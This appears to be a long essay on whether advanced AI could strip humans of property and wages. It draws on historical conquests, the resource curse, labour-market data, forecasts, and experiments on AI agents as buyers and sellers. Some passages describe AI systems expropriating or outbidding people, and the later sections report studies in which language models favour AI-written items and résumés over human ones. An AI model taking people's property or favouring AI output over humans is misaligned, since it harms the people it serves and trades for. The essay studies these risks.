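
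### The Cherokee removal

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi has to explain why the fear of being next did not stop Americans from taking Native land. He accepts that Native Americans lost more than most conquered peoples but doubts that taking all their land was in the Americans' interest. He says Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the United States could acquire the rest without harming them. This worked well for the Cherokee until President Andrew Jackson abandoned it. Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep whites off Cherokee land. He adds that the betrayal made other tribes less willing to negotiate, which worsened some costly wars.

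The historical record supports parts of this account. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, find that ideology was the main influence on how House members voted in 1830. In studies of Congress, though, ideology usually means a member's general political outlook, so the finding doesn't show that racism decided the vote. Weak policing was also a problem. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington sent troops to evict settlers from treaty land, but more arrived.

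Removal was less a break with Jefferson than Assadi suggests. *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (2025) recounts that Jefferson proposed moving eastern tribes across the Mississippi as early as 1803, and believed they had to assimilate or leave. The Cherokee largely did assimilate. By the 1830s they had a written constitution and productive farms, some worked by slaves. They sued in the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory.

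None of this saved their land, which had become more valuable after a gold discovery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty agreeing to move, though the treaty was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The federal government said it could not protect the Cherokee from Georgia, but it used soldiers to march them to what is now Oklahoma. The state had the means to remove the owners and chose not to use them against the intruders, so weak policing cannot be the whole explanation.

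Settlers' own property remained secure, which is the more serious difficulty for Assadi. Carlos and colleagues argue that strong property rights for settlers developed alongside growing disregard for those of Native nations. In 1840, soon after the Cherokee removal, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no country loved property more keenly than the United States. Like the hen-owner's neighbours in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, farmers in Ohio did not conclude from the removal that the government would take their farms too.

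Assadi's counterexample is Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it began persecuting Christians of Jewish descent. Persecution can spread beyond its first victims, but in the United States the people with most reason to fear being next were other tribes. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Delaware, Shawnee and others had formed an alliance. Native forces destroyed an American army in 1791 but lost a decisive battle in 1794 and gave up most of Ohio the following year. Assadi hopes weaker AI systems would resist in this way if stronger ones robbed people. The alliance made expansion harder for a few years but did not stop it.

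### India and Tasmania

Assadi also points out that conquerors rarely take everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Princely states still covered around two fifths of the subcontinent when British rule ended.

British rule in India also threatened property. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and it refused to recognise adopted heirs. In Bengal, it fixed a land tax in 1793 and auctioned the estates of landlords who paid late. Many old families lost their land this way, even though the law on who could own land had not changed. A land tax set by AI voters could similarly force people to sell.

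Britain also had good reason to leave most Indian farmers where they were, because it sent few settlers to India and paid for its government there largely by taxing harvests. In this, Britain resembled the patient AI in Henry Thompson's model, which taxes people. India's history is therefore weak evidence about how a stronger power would treat people whose work it did not need.

The colonists in Tasmania, by contrast, had little use for Tasmanian labour, because they wanted the grasslands for sheep and had convicts to do the work. Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the conqueror's interest. He notes that the sea had cut the Tasmanians off for about 12,000 years and that they had lost much of their technology, and he compares them to a human group from half a million years ago. After a brief war, colonists moved the surviving Tasmanians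 to a penal settlement, where they gradually died out.

This account is wrong in several respects. The Tasmanians were modern humans with languages of their own, and some learned to read and write English within a few years. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. This contradicts Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds also argues that the last fighters stopped fighting on negotiated terms, which the colony then broke. The people did not die out entirely, since thousands of Tasmanians today trace their descent from them.

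These corrections make the Tasmanian case more worrying for people facing AI. The fate of a people who could not negotiate at all would be weak evidence about people who can. But if the Tasmanians made an agreement and then lost everything because they could not enforce it, their position was much closer to the one pessimists foresee.

### The conditions Assadi thinks matter

Assadi infers from these cases that three conditions make expropriation more likely: a large gap in ability, the lack of a shared legal system, and sudden contact between two separate societies. He therefore expects people to be safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside people under the same laws.

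American history suggests that a gap in ability matters mainly through its effect on the balance of power. Treaty terms grew harsher in the 1820s even as the Cherokee were adopting more of the settlers' technology and institutions. The number of settlers grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, a much larger increase than in their sophistication. AI systems could multiply far faster, so even if they were only modestly more skilled than people, the balance of power might not stay stable for long.

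A shared legal system helped some tribes. In Michigan, the government pressed Native communities to move west in the late 1830s, but only 651 of around 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living in Michigan on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think the Michigan communities succeeded partly because settlers wanted land less there than in Georgia. The Cherokee used the law just as skilfully, but it did not protect them in Georgia, where land was worth more. Neither group had much influence over the people who made the law, and the United States did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924.

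Gradual contact did not protect Native Americans either. More than two centuries passed between the first lasting English settlement, in 1607, and the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which left plenty of time for trade, treaties and intermarriage. Assadi could reply that the two societies stayed mostly separate, whereas people and AI systems might belong to the same firms and even share ownership of them. That difference would be important, but only if people still had a useful role in those firms, or had rights that did not depend on their usefulness.

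### States that do not need their people's work

Britain had a reason to keep Indian farmers productive. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could take away that kind of reason, because powerful institutions invest in people largely for profit. A government funded by taxes on wages gains from schools, roads and hospitals that make workers more productive, and a firm gains from training its staff. If AI does the work instead, both can grow richer while investing less in people. Drago and Laine expect the change to begin inside companies, with AI replacing junior employees first, then more senior ones.

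They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to be governed worse than their wealth would suggest. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison, and Goldstein and Salib reply that it depends on who owns the resource. Research on oil states gives both sides some support.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found, using data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997, that countries relying heavily on oil exports were less democratic than others after allowing for differences in income. Ross offered three explanations. A government with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so its citizens make fewer demands. It can also pay for more soldiers and police. Finally, oil can enrich a country without drawing people into the kinds of skilled work that help them organise.

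Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past, because oil countries might have been autocratic for reasons that predated the oil. Their records went back to the nineteenth century for some countries. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

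If Andersen and Ross are right, oil weakens democracy when the money goes directly to the state. This supports Goldstein and Salib's point about ownership. It also means that public ownership of AI, which some people propose as a way to share its profits, could make a government less dependent on its citizens.

Norway is the standard counterexample. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, and found its large oil fields only in 1969. Voters already controlled the government that received the oil money, and the state now saves much of it in a public fund. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their government has always depended on them. Although Norway shows that established institutions can survive a large inflow of easy revenue, it leaves open whether they would survive if citizens' work became worthless.

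Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait come closer to living on rent alone. Their rulers give them well-paid public jobs, free healthcare and subsidised housing, but comparatively little control over the government. Migrants do most of the work in both countries and have far fewer rights than citizens. The rulers need the migrants' labour but share the oil wealth mainly with citizens. What people receive therefore depends on whether the rulers regard them as members of the community, as well as on whether they are productive.

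Such generosity is far from universal. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, but much of its population remained poor. Drago and Laine's argument explains why a government with oil income might neglect its people, but not why some governments spend heavily on them. Rulers have reasons to share that have little to do with taxing wages, such as fear of revolt, family ties and a wish to be popular. An AI-run state might have none of these reasons, or its designers might have given it better reasons to share.

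### Differences between settlers and AI systems

Settlers wanted the fertile land that Native farmers were already using. Data centres and solar panels do not need good soil, so AI systems could expand for some time in deserts and other places where few people live. This would delay competition with people but might not prevent it, because the best sites are limited and the stronger party's needs can change, as they did when gold was found in the Lakotas' Black Hills.

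In another respect, people facing AI could be worse off than Native Americans were. Native Americans who lost their land could still work for wages. Settlers often treated them badly, but an employer could profit from hiring them, however poor they were. If AI did everything more cheaply, people who lost their property would have no wages to fall back on.

Native Americans also kept legal and moral claims that became more valuable later. When Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, it agreed to honour the about 368 already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Tribes still rely on these treaties in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never ended the Creek reservation in Oklahoma. The ruling gave the tribe legal authority over a large area, though it did not return privately owned land.

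Compensation has been limited and slow. In the 1940s Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear tribes' claims over lost land. Jones (2018) notes that its conservative founders wanted to end the tribes' separate legal status, but argues from the commission's decisions that it became a modest, symbolic step towards keeping federal promises. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, 103 years after the United States took them. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

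## Measurements and forecasts so far

Most of what people might lose to AI still lies in the future, so as of December 2026 researchers can measure only the first steps of the pessimistic argument. They can test how much paid work AI systems can do, whether employers are hiring fewer people, and whether data centres are making electricity, chips and land more expensive for everyone else.

### How much paid work AI can do

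The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that people have already done for money. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, game design, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators then compare this version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

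In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged nearly half of the AI systems' work poor quality and more than a third incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's rate as 41.3%. The other models in the table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so the release nearly doubled the best score.

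The rate gives a $50 logo and a $10,000 design equal weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, about 1.2%, because it succeeded mainly at cheap ones. If Fable 5.2 has the same tendency, it can do less than 41.3% of this work by value.

Steady progress on such a test could still change the market suddenly. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and running an AI agent and checking its work costs the client $35. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails will pay, on average, $35 plus $200 times the chance of failure. This comes to $230 if the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, which is more than the freelancer alone would charge, and about $152 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. Above a success rate of 17.5%, clients save money on average by trying the AI first on every project of this kind, even if it still fails at most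 of them.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical jobs, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they excluded.

Physical work is the most important omission, since Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. AI has improved here too. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for the previous version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the underlying model also designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But a firm that wants to replace its cleaners has to buy physical robots, which cost far more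 to add than simulated ones. The argument's first step requires AI to surpass people at all productive work, and on this evidence it can match them on somewhat less than half of one kind of work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were already making people less valuable to employers, the effect should appear first in the occupations where it can do most of the tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from the American payroll company ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

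Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

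The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than other young workers. American farmers gave up horses in a similar way, by keeping the animals they had and not breeding replacements. If the same thing is happening to junior programmers, employment figures will show only part of the fall in demand for some years.

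The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to classify occupations by how people use AI in them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but was flat or rising where people mostly work with it. This fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation can benefit workers as long as enough tasks still need them.

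However, education could explain part of the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and demand for young graduates might have weakened for other reasons. In an analysis comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, which is small enough to be due to chance. But adjusting for the share of graduates might remove a real effect of AI, because AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates offer employers.

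The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews studies with conflicting results, including survey data in which unemployment rose less in exposed jobs than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

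They are firmer in reporting no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that wants to help workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office work as a whole. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the ADP records, the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

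The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the choice of trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, made a similar estimate earlier in the year in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using growth from 2015 to 2019 as the baseline. That gap is twice as large because employment grew faster in those years than over the longer period. Neither baseline shows what employers would have done without AI. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

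RAISE US also has partners with a stake in the subject, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It's hard to say which way this would bias a report, since an AI company might want to seem powerful while avoiding blame.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that a core group of white-collar industries accounts for over 40% of American GDP and 20% of employment, and that its output rose over three years while its workforce shrank. Partial automation would produce this pattern, but manufacturing showed the same pattern in the 2000s, when trade with China and offshoring were among the causes. The lost factory jobs never came back, but Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that growth in other sectors kept unemployment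 to an average of only 4.6% in 2006, when American factories employed 18% fewer people than in 2000.

Displaced workers still have growing sectors to move to, although the argument about economic irrelevance assumes that they will eventually have none. In his conversation with Patel, Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is at its highest since 2000. He is more worried about a slow decline like that of telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, when automatic exchanges replaced them and most found other work at lower pay. Nobody declared an emergency then, though governments might if unemployment rose by two or three percentage points in a few months.

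### Europe and Canada

Evidence from other countries points to smaller effects. Banque de France research published in October 2026 found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

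The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had seen any gain in productivity. They expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

A Banque de France (2026) survey of euro area firms found that manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively expected their workforces to grow faster. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already expanding can more easily afford to experiment with it. Firms that use AI more may also be taking business from competitors that employ more people.

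A Statistics Canada study from autumn 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI. This supports the view that something else, such as a generally weak job market, explains part of the American gap too.

### Pay

A fall in the value of human work should eventually lower wages, but American studies disagree about whether AI has affected pay or employment so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted the number of young workers but not their base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They find that real wage growth since 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, and they detect no effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28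 billion a year in total, or about $4,800 each.

Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. They found the largest effect, a 24.3% decline, among service workers and no significant effect among top earners. That is surprising if AI is responsible, since current systems are best at computer work, and the result may reflect some other change in low-paid jobs. The ADP records are more detailed, but base pay excludes bonuses and provides little information about people who never got hired.

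Even Edlich and Slok's figure is far from wages too low to keep a person alive. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. Finding work has become harder for them, but the great majority still have jobs.

### Labour's share of income

The growth models predict that labour's share of income will fall towards zero if machines can do everything. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for businesses outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, as does Imas, and both stress how stable it has been.

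Much of this disagreement is about accounting. In 2019 American national income was about $22 trillion before depreciation and about $18 trillion after it. If workers received $12 trillion, their share would be 55% of the first figure and 67% of the second. Statisticians also have to decide how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for her work and how much is profit from her shop. Some employees receive stock options that count as capital gains, not pay. And when statisticians began treating spending on software as investment, measured output rose but pay did not, so labour's measured share fell.

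Imas told Patel that one study found no fall in labor's share of American income when the accounting rules are held constant. If the share has fallen, the decline began well before language models. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in developed countries has historically moved between 20 and 40%, so a change of a few points is within the normal range and is weak evidence about AI's effect.

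Trammell prefers a measure that follows the whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a gadget for $100, of which $20 goes to its own workers and $80 pays for machines. If the company that made the machines paid $40 of that $80 to its workers, labour's share is 60%, although the factory's own wages are only 20% of the price. Trammell calls capital's share, measured this way, the network-adjusted capital share. In the American computer and electronics industry, which uses some of the most advanced machinery in the world, it has stayed at around 50%.

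He expects it to reach 100% for at least some goods, once machines can mine the ore, build the factories and make the next generation of machines. Reaching 100% would be a much clearer sign of the third step in the pessimistic argument, in which AI systems trade mainly with one another, than any change in the overall labour share. So far, computers and other electronics still depend on a lot of paid human work, much of which buyers don't see.

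### Electricity, chips, water and land

Data centres already compete with households for some resources, including electricity. They are the closest present-day test of people being outbid, but an imperfect one, because people own the firms that buy the electricity and those firms mostly serve human customers. The test can show how demand from machines affects prices, but not how AI systems would behave as buyers.

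Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, and projected that they would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The effect on prices has been clearest in the region served by PJM, a grid operator for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for promising to be available when demand is highest. The auction price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024, $270 for the next year, and $329, the most the rules allowed, for the year beginning in June 2026.

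PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for the year beginning in June 2025 to data centres, including some not yet built. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Households paid more for the same supply without being outbid by a data centre.

A separate Berkeley Lab study found that between 2019 and 2024, retail prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew more, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of wires and power stations over more sales. The two findings are compatible because more customers make the grid cheaper for everyone while it has spare capacity, and more expensive once it runs short. Power stations can take many years to plan and build, so for a time electricity behaves like land in Barnett's model.

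Governments can also decide who pays for new power infrastructure. In 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres served by one utility, AEP Ohio, to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. This protects other customers from paying for lines and power stations built for data centres that never open. The order worked because the regulator could still enforce it against the buyers, which is a matter for the fourth step of the argument rather than a matter of prices.

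The chip industry now finds it more profitable to supply machines than people. Patel notes that an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips exist. As AI models improve, the same chip can do more valuable work. Memory makers have meanwhile moved production towards AI servers, and the price of many memory kits for home computers more than doubled in late 2025. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers.

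Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen to farms and pharmacies. But memory for a home computer is not a necessity, and manufacturers can respond to high prices by building more factories. They have often built too many, and prices have collapsed.

Water and land are much less scarce nationally. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home in a year. The power stations that supply them use several times more. If the country had 5,000 data centres and each took up 100 acres, far more than most do, they would cover less than 0.03% of the lower 48 states.

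Land prices can still rise very high in particular places. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, land for them has sold for well over $1 million an acre, more than a thousand times the price of the Montana pasture in Trammell and Patel's example. A family looking to build a house there cannot match that price. Families who already owned land could sell it at a large profit, and the county has used taxes on data-centre equipment to lower its tax rate on homes. This matches, on a very small scale, the prediction from Barnett's model that owners gain from the bidding while people who need to buy or rent lose.

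### Forecasts of automation and wages

None of these measurements comes close to showing economic irrelevance, so the argument depends on forecasts. Barnett's guess about wages is the most directly relevant. The others are about the arrival of AI that could replace people.

| Event | Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by 2047 |
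| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by 2116 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts, spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| Human wages fall below subsistence | Barnett, January 2025 | 1 in 3 by 2045; 2 in 3 by 2125 |

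The 2023 forecasts come from a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on ants, and colleagues. Trammell's essay on human services takes its date for full automation, soon after 2100, from this survey. The survey's dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. They should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The change in wording made a bigger difference to the forecast than most disagreements between experts do. The researchers asked about occupations may have pictured surgeons and judges, while those asked about tasks pictured something more abstract.

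The 2026 forecasts are a panel's answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so that record may not carry over to questions about the 2040s. The panel answered in April and May, months before Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index. The question also leaves out physical jobs, in which people could keep earning wages long after AI had overtaken every lawyer and accountant.

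Barnett must expect AGI much sooner than this panel does. Wages could hardly fall below subsistence by 2045 unless AI could do nearly all work by then, and the panel's medians suggest that the chance of that is under a half. If so, Barnett's 1 in 3 chance of a wage collapse by 2045 would mean that wages were more likely than not to collapse soon after AGI arrived. But Barnett also thinks that new technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI.

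His two probabilities also imply that wages are more likely to collapse in any given year before 2045 than after it. A 1 in 3 chance over 20 years is about 2% a year. If wages survive until 2045, the chance that they collapse in the following 80 years is one half, or about 0.9% a year. If scarce land were the main cause, as in his long-run argument, the risk would rise over time. The early risk therefore has to come mostly from AI workers multiplying faster than investors can build factories and railways for them to use.

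Barnett gives several reasons for not putting the probability above 1 in 3. Governments might protect workers from competition, customers might prefer human workers, and people might not trust AI systems with management and government for some time. His equation does not include these judgements about politics and taste. He presents the numbers as guesses. They mainly show how seriously he takes the possibility, and nobody can check them until 2045.

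Economists' forecasts for the labour market also disagree in every direction, according to a 2026 analysis by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh that Imas mentions. Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions discussed earlier, including whether land will be scarce, whether investors can build factories as fast as they add AI workers, and whether people will pay for human company.

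Imas thinks that forecasts by individuals are worth little. He cites Ricardo, who came to fear that the machines of the Industrial Revolution would leave workers unemployed. Ricardo was right that machines would take over most of the jobs he knew, but he did not foresee that people would spend the money they saved on services that hardly existed yet. Imas would rather combine many opinions in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. These markets should work for next year's unemployment rate but are less suited to wages in 2045, because bettors would have to tie up their money for two decades and trust that someone would still enforce the bet.

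He also wants much better data. Economists do not know how much demand for most services would rise if AI made them cheaper. They also do not know how much extra a patient would pay to hear a diagnosis from a doctor instead of a machine, though researchers could find out by offering people the choice. The main American database of what each occupation involves is rarely updated.

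## Experiments on human-made goods and AI traders

Imas and his colleagues have already run one experiment of the kind he recommends, using art prints instead of diagnoses. As he described it to Patel, participants named the most they would pay for a print, under rules that committed them to paying real money. The researchers told each participant that either a person or an AI had made the print, and that there was either one copy or 500. People offered much more for human-made prints than for AI-made ones when there was only one copy, but their offers for human-made prints were much lower when there were 500. Imas thinks the offers fell because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist.

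He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI-made prints. But his essay on scarcity reports a 21% gain in value for an exclusive AI print, so he was probably simplifying when he spoke to Patel.

The premium for human work shrinks as copies multiply, so it may not support many jobs for artists. Suppose buyers would pay an extra $50 for a unique drawing by a human artist, but only an extra $5 for one of 500 prints. The prints would earn a larger total premium, $2,500 instead of $50, but one artist could supply all 500 buyers. A taste for human work would support far more jobs in nursing or teaching, where each customer takes up some of a worker's time. An experiment with prints can't measure how much people would pay for human nurses or teachers.

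### What people say and what they pay

People tend to rate creative work lower when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed people the same paintings with different labels. Participants liked the paintings less and found them less beautiful and less profound when they were labeled as AI-made. Other researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

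People give up nothing when they answer a survey, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested what they would actually give up. The researchers recruited 654 Americans to read the start of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the readers that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half believe it was Brown.

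Partway through the story, the researchers stopped and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read on. This gave readers no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them.

Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. Yet the average amount of money they offered differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the typing time by less than 2%. About 37% of all participants said they valued human writing more and would pay extra for it, but even among them, the label made no detectable difference to the amount offered.

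The readers had already begun the story when they named a price, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any dislike of its author. They also made their offers in private, whereas some people may buy human work partly so that others will notice. Still, the result fits the one for art prints reasonably well, because anyone can copy a text as often as they like.

An auction study is harder to reconcile with the art-print experiment. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) set out to use a survey to choose pictures whose origin people could not detect, then sell human-made and AI-made ones for real money. Their 2025 paper on the results is titled *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger auction, still predicts that buyers will bid less for AI work, both pictures and mugs printed with haiku.

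Researchers at Columbia Business School found that people valued human-made art more when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when they judged it without any reference to AI. This suggests that human artists could benefit from the spread of AI art, as long as buyers can tell the two apart. But it doesn't explain the premium that Imas found, because each of his participants considered a print from only one kind of maker. Exclusivity may partly explain that premium, which was largest when he offered the only copy.

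Sales data are also mixed. Goldberg and Lam studied an online platform with nearly 500 million images and videos, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Buyers there chose AI-generated images over human-made ones, and the researchers conclude that AI is likely to crowd out other producers. Many of these buyers are businesses or bloggers who need a picture for a pamphlet or an article, so they have little reason to care who made it.

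Fortune (2026) reports the opposite pattern for apps, where products made with AI were less popular. A researcher named Zhang suggests two possible reasons. AI lets inexperienced people build apps, which may be worse, or buyers may value scarcity and the human contribution. The reason matters for forecasting wages, because if buyers avoid AI-made apps for their quality, the human advantage will disappear as AI improves. If AI does everything better, that advantage could last only if buyers prefer human involvement itself.

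### When AI does the buying

Human preferences will have less influence on sales if people leave their shopping to AI agents. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents would treat human sellers fairly. Kulveit, a co-author, also published work on gradual disempowerment that year.

Laurito and colleagues used a method similar to that of hiring discrimination studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. They had a language model choose between two comparable items (products, academic papers or films), one described by a person and the other by a language model. Heise's *AI systems prefer their own texts* lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The models consistently favoured the items with AI-written descriptions.

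AI might have written better descriptions, so the researchers also gave the choices to people. On average, people picked the AI-described items less often than the models did. This makes bias a more likely explanation, but the descriptions may have contained useful details that people skimmed over. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A later experiment found a similar bias in hiring. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models' bias towards their own résumés over human-written ones ranged from 68% to 88%, even with content quality held constant. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés came from the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

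The models in this experiment also preferred their own résumés to those by other models, so the bias is not evidence of loyalty among AI systems. People can also get around it fairly easily by asking a model to rewrite their text. Laurito and colleagues expect AI buyers to favour AI sellers and people who use AI in this way over people who don't. The bias would then work like a fee for entering the market, which would hurt people without access to a suitable model but would not shut everyone out. This only weakly supports the prediction that AI systems will trade mainly with one another.

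Slow replies could hurt human sellers more than their prose style. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for businesses. Every model they tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as higher quality. In such a market, a plumber who answered messages only in the evening would lose nearly every job, even if his work was excellent. Customers could tell their agents to wait for several offers, but the plumber would be safer using his own agent.

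### Strong agents against weak ones

Once people rely on agents, their income depends partly on how good those agents are. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco told its AI model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy, and on what terms. Each had $100 to spend. For a week, Claude agents advertised the goods and negotiated prices without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

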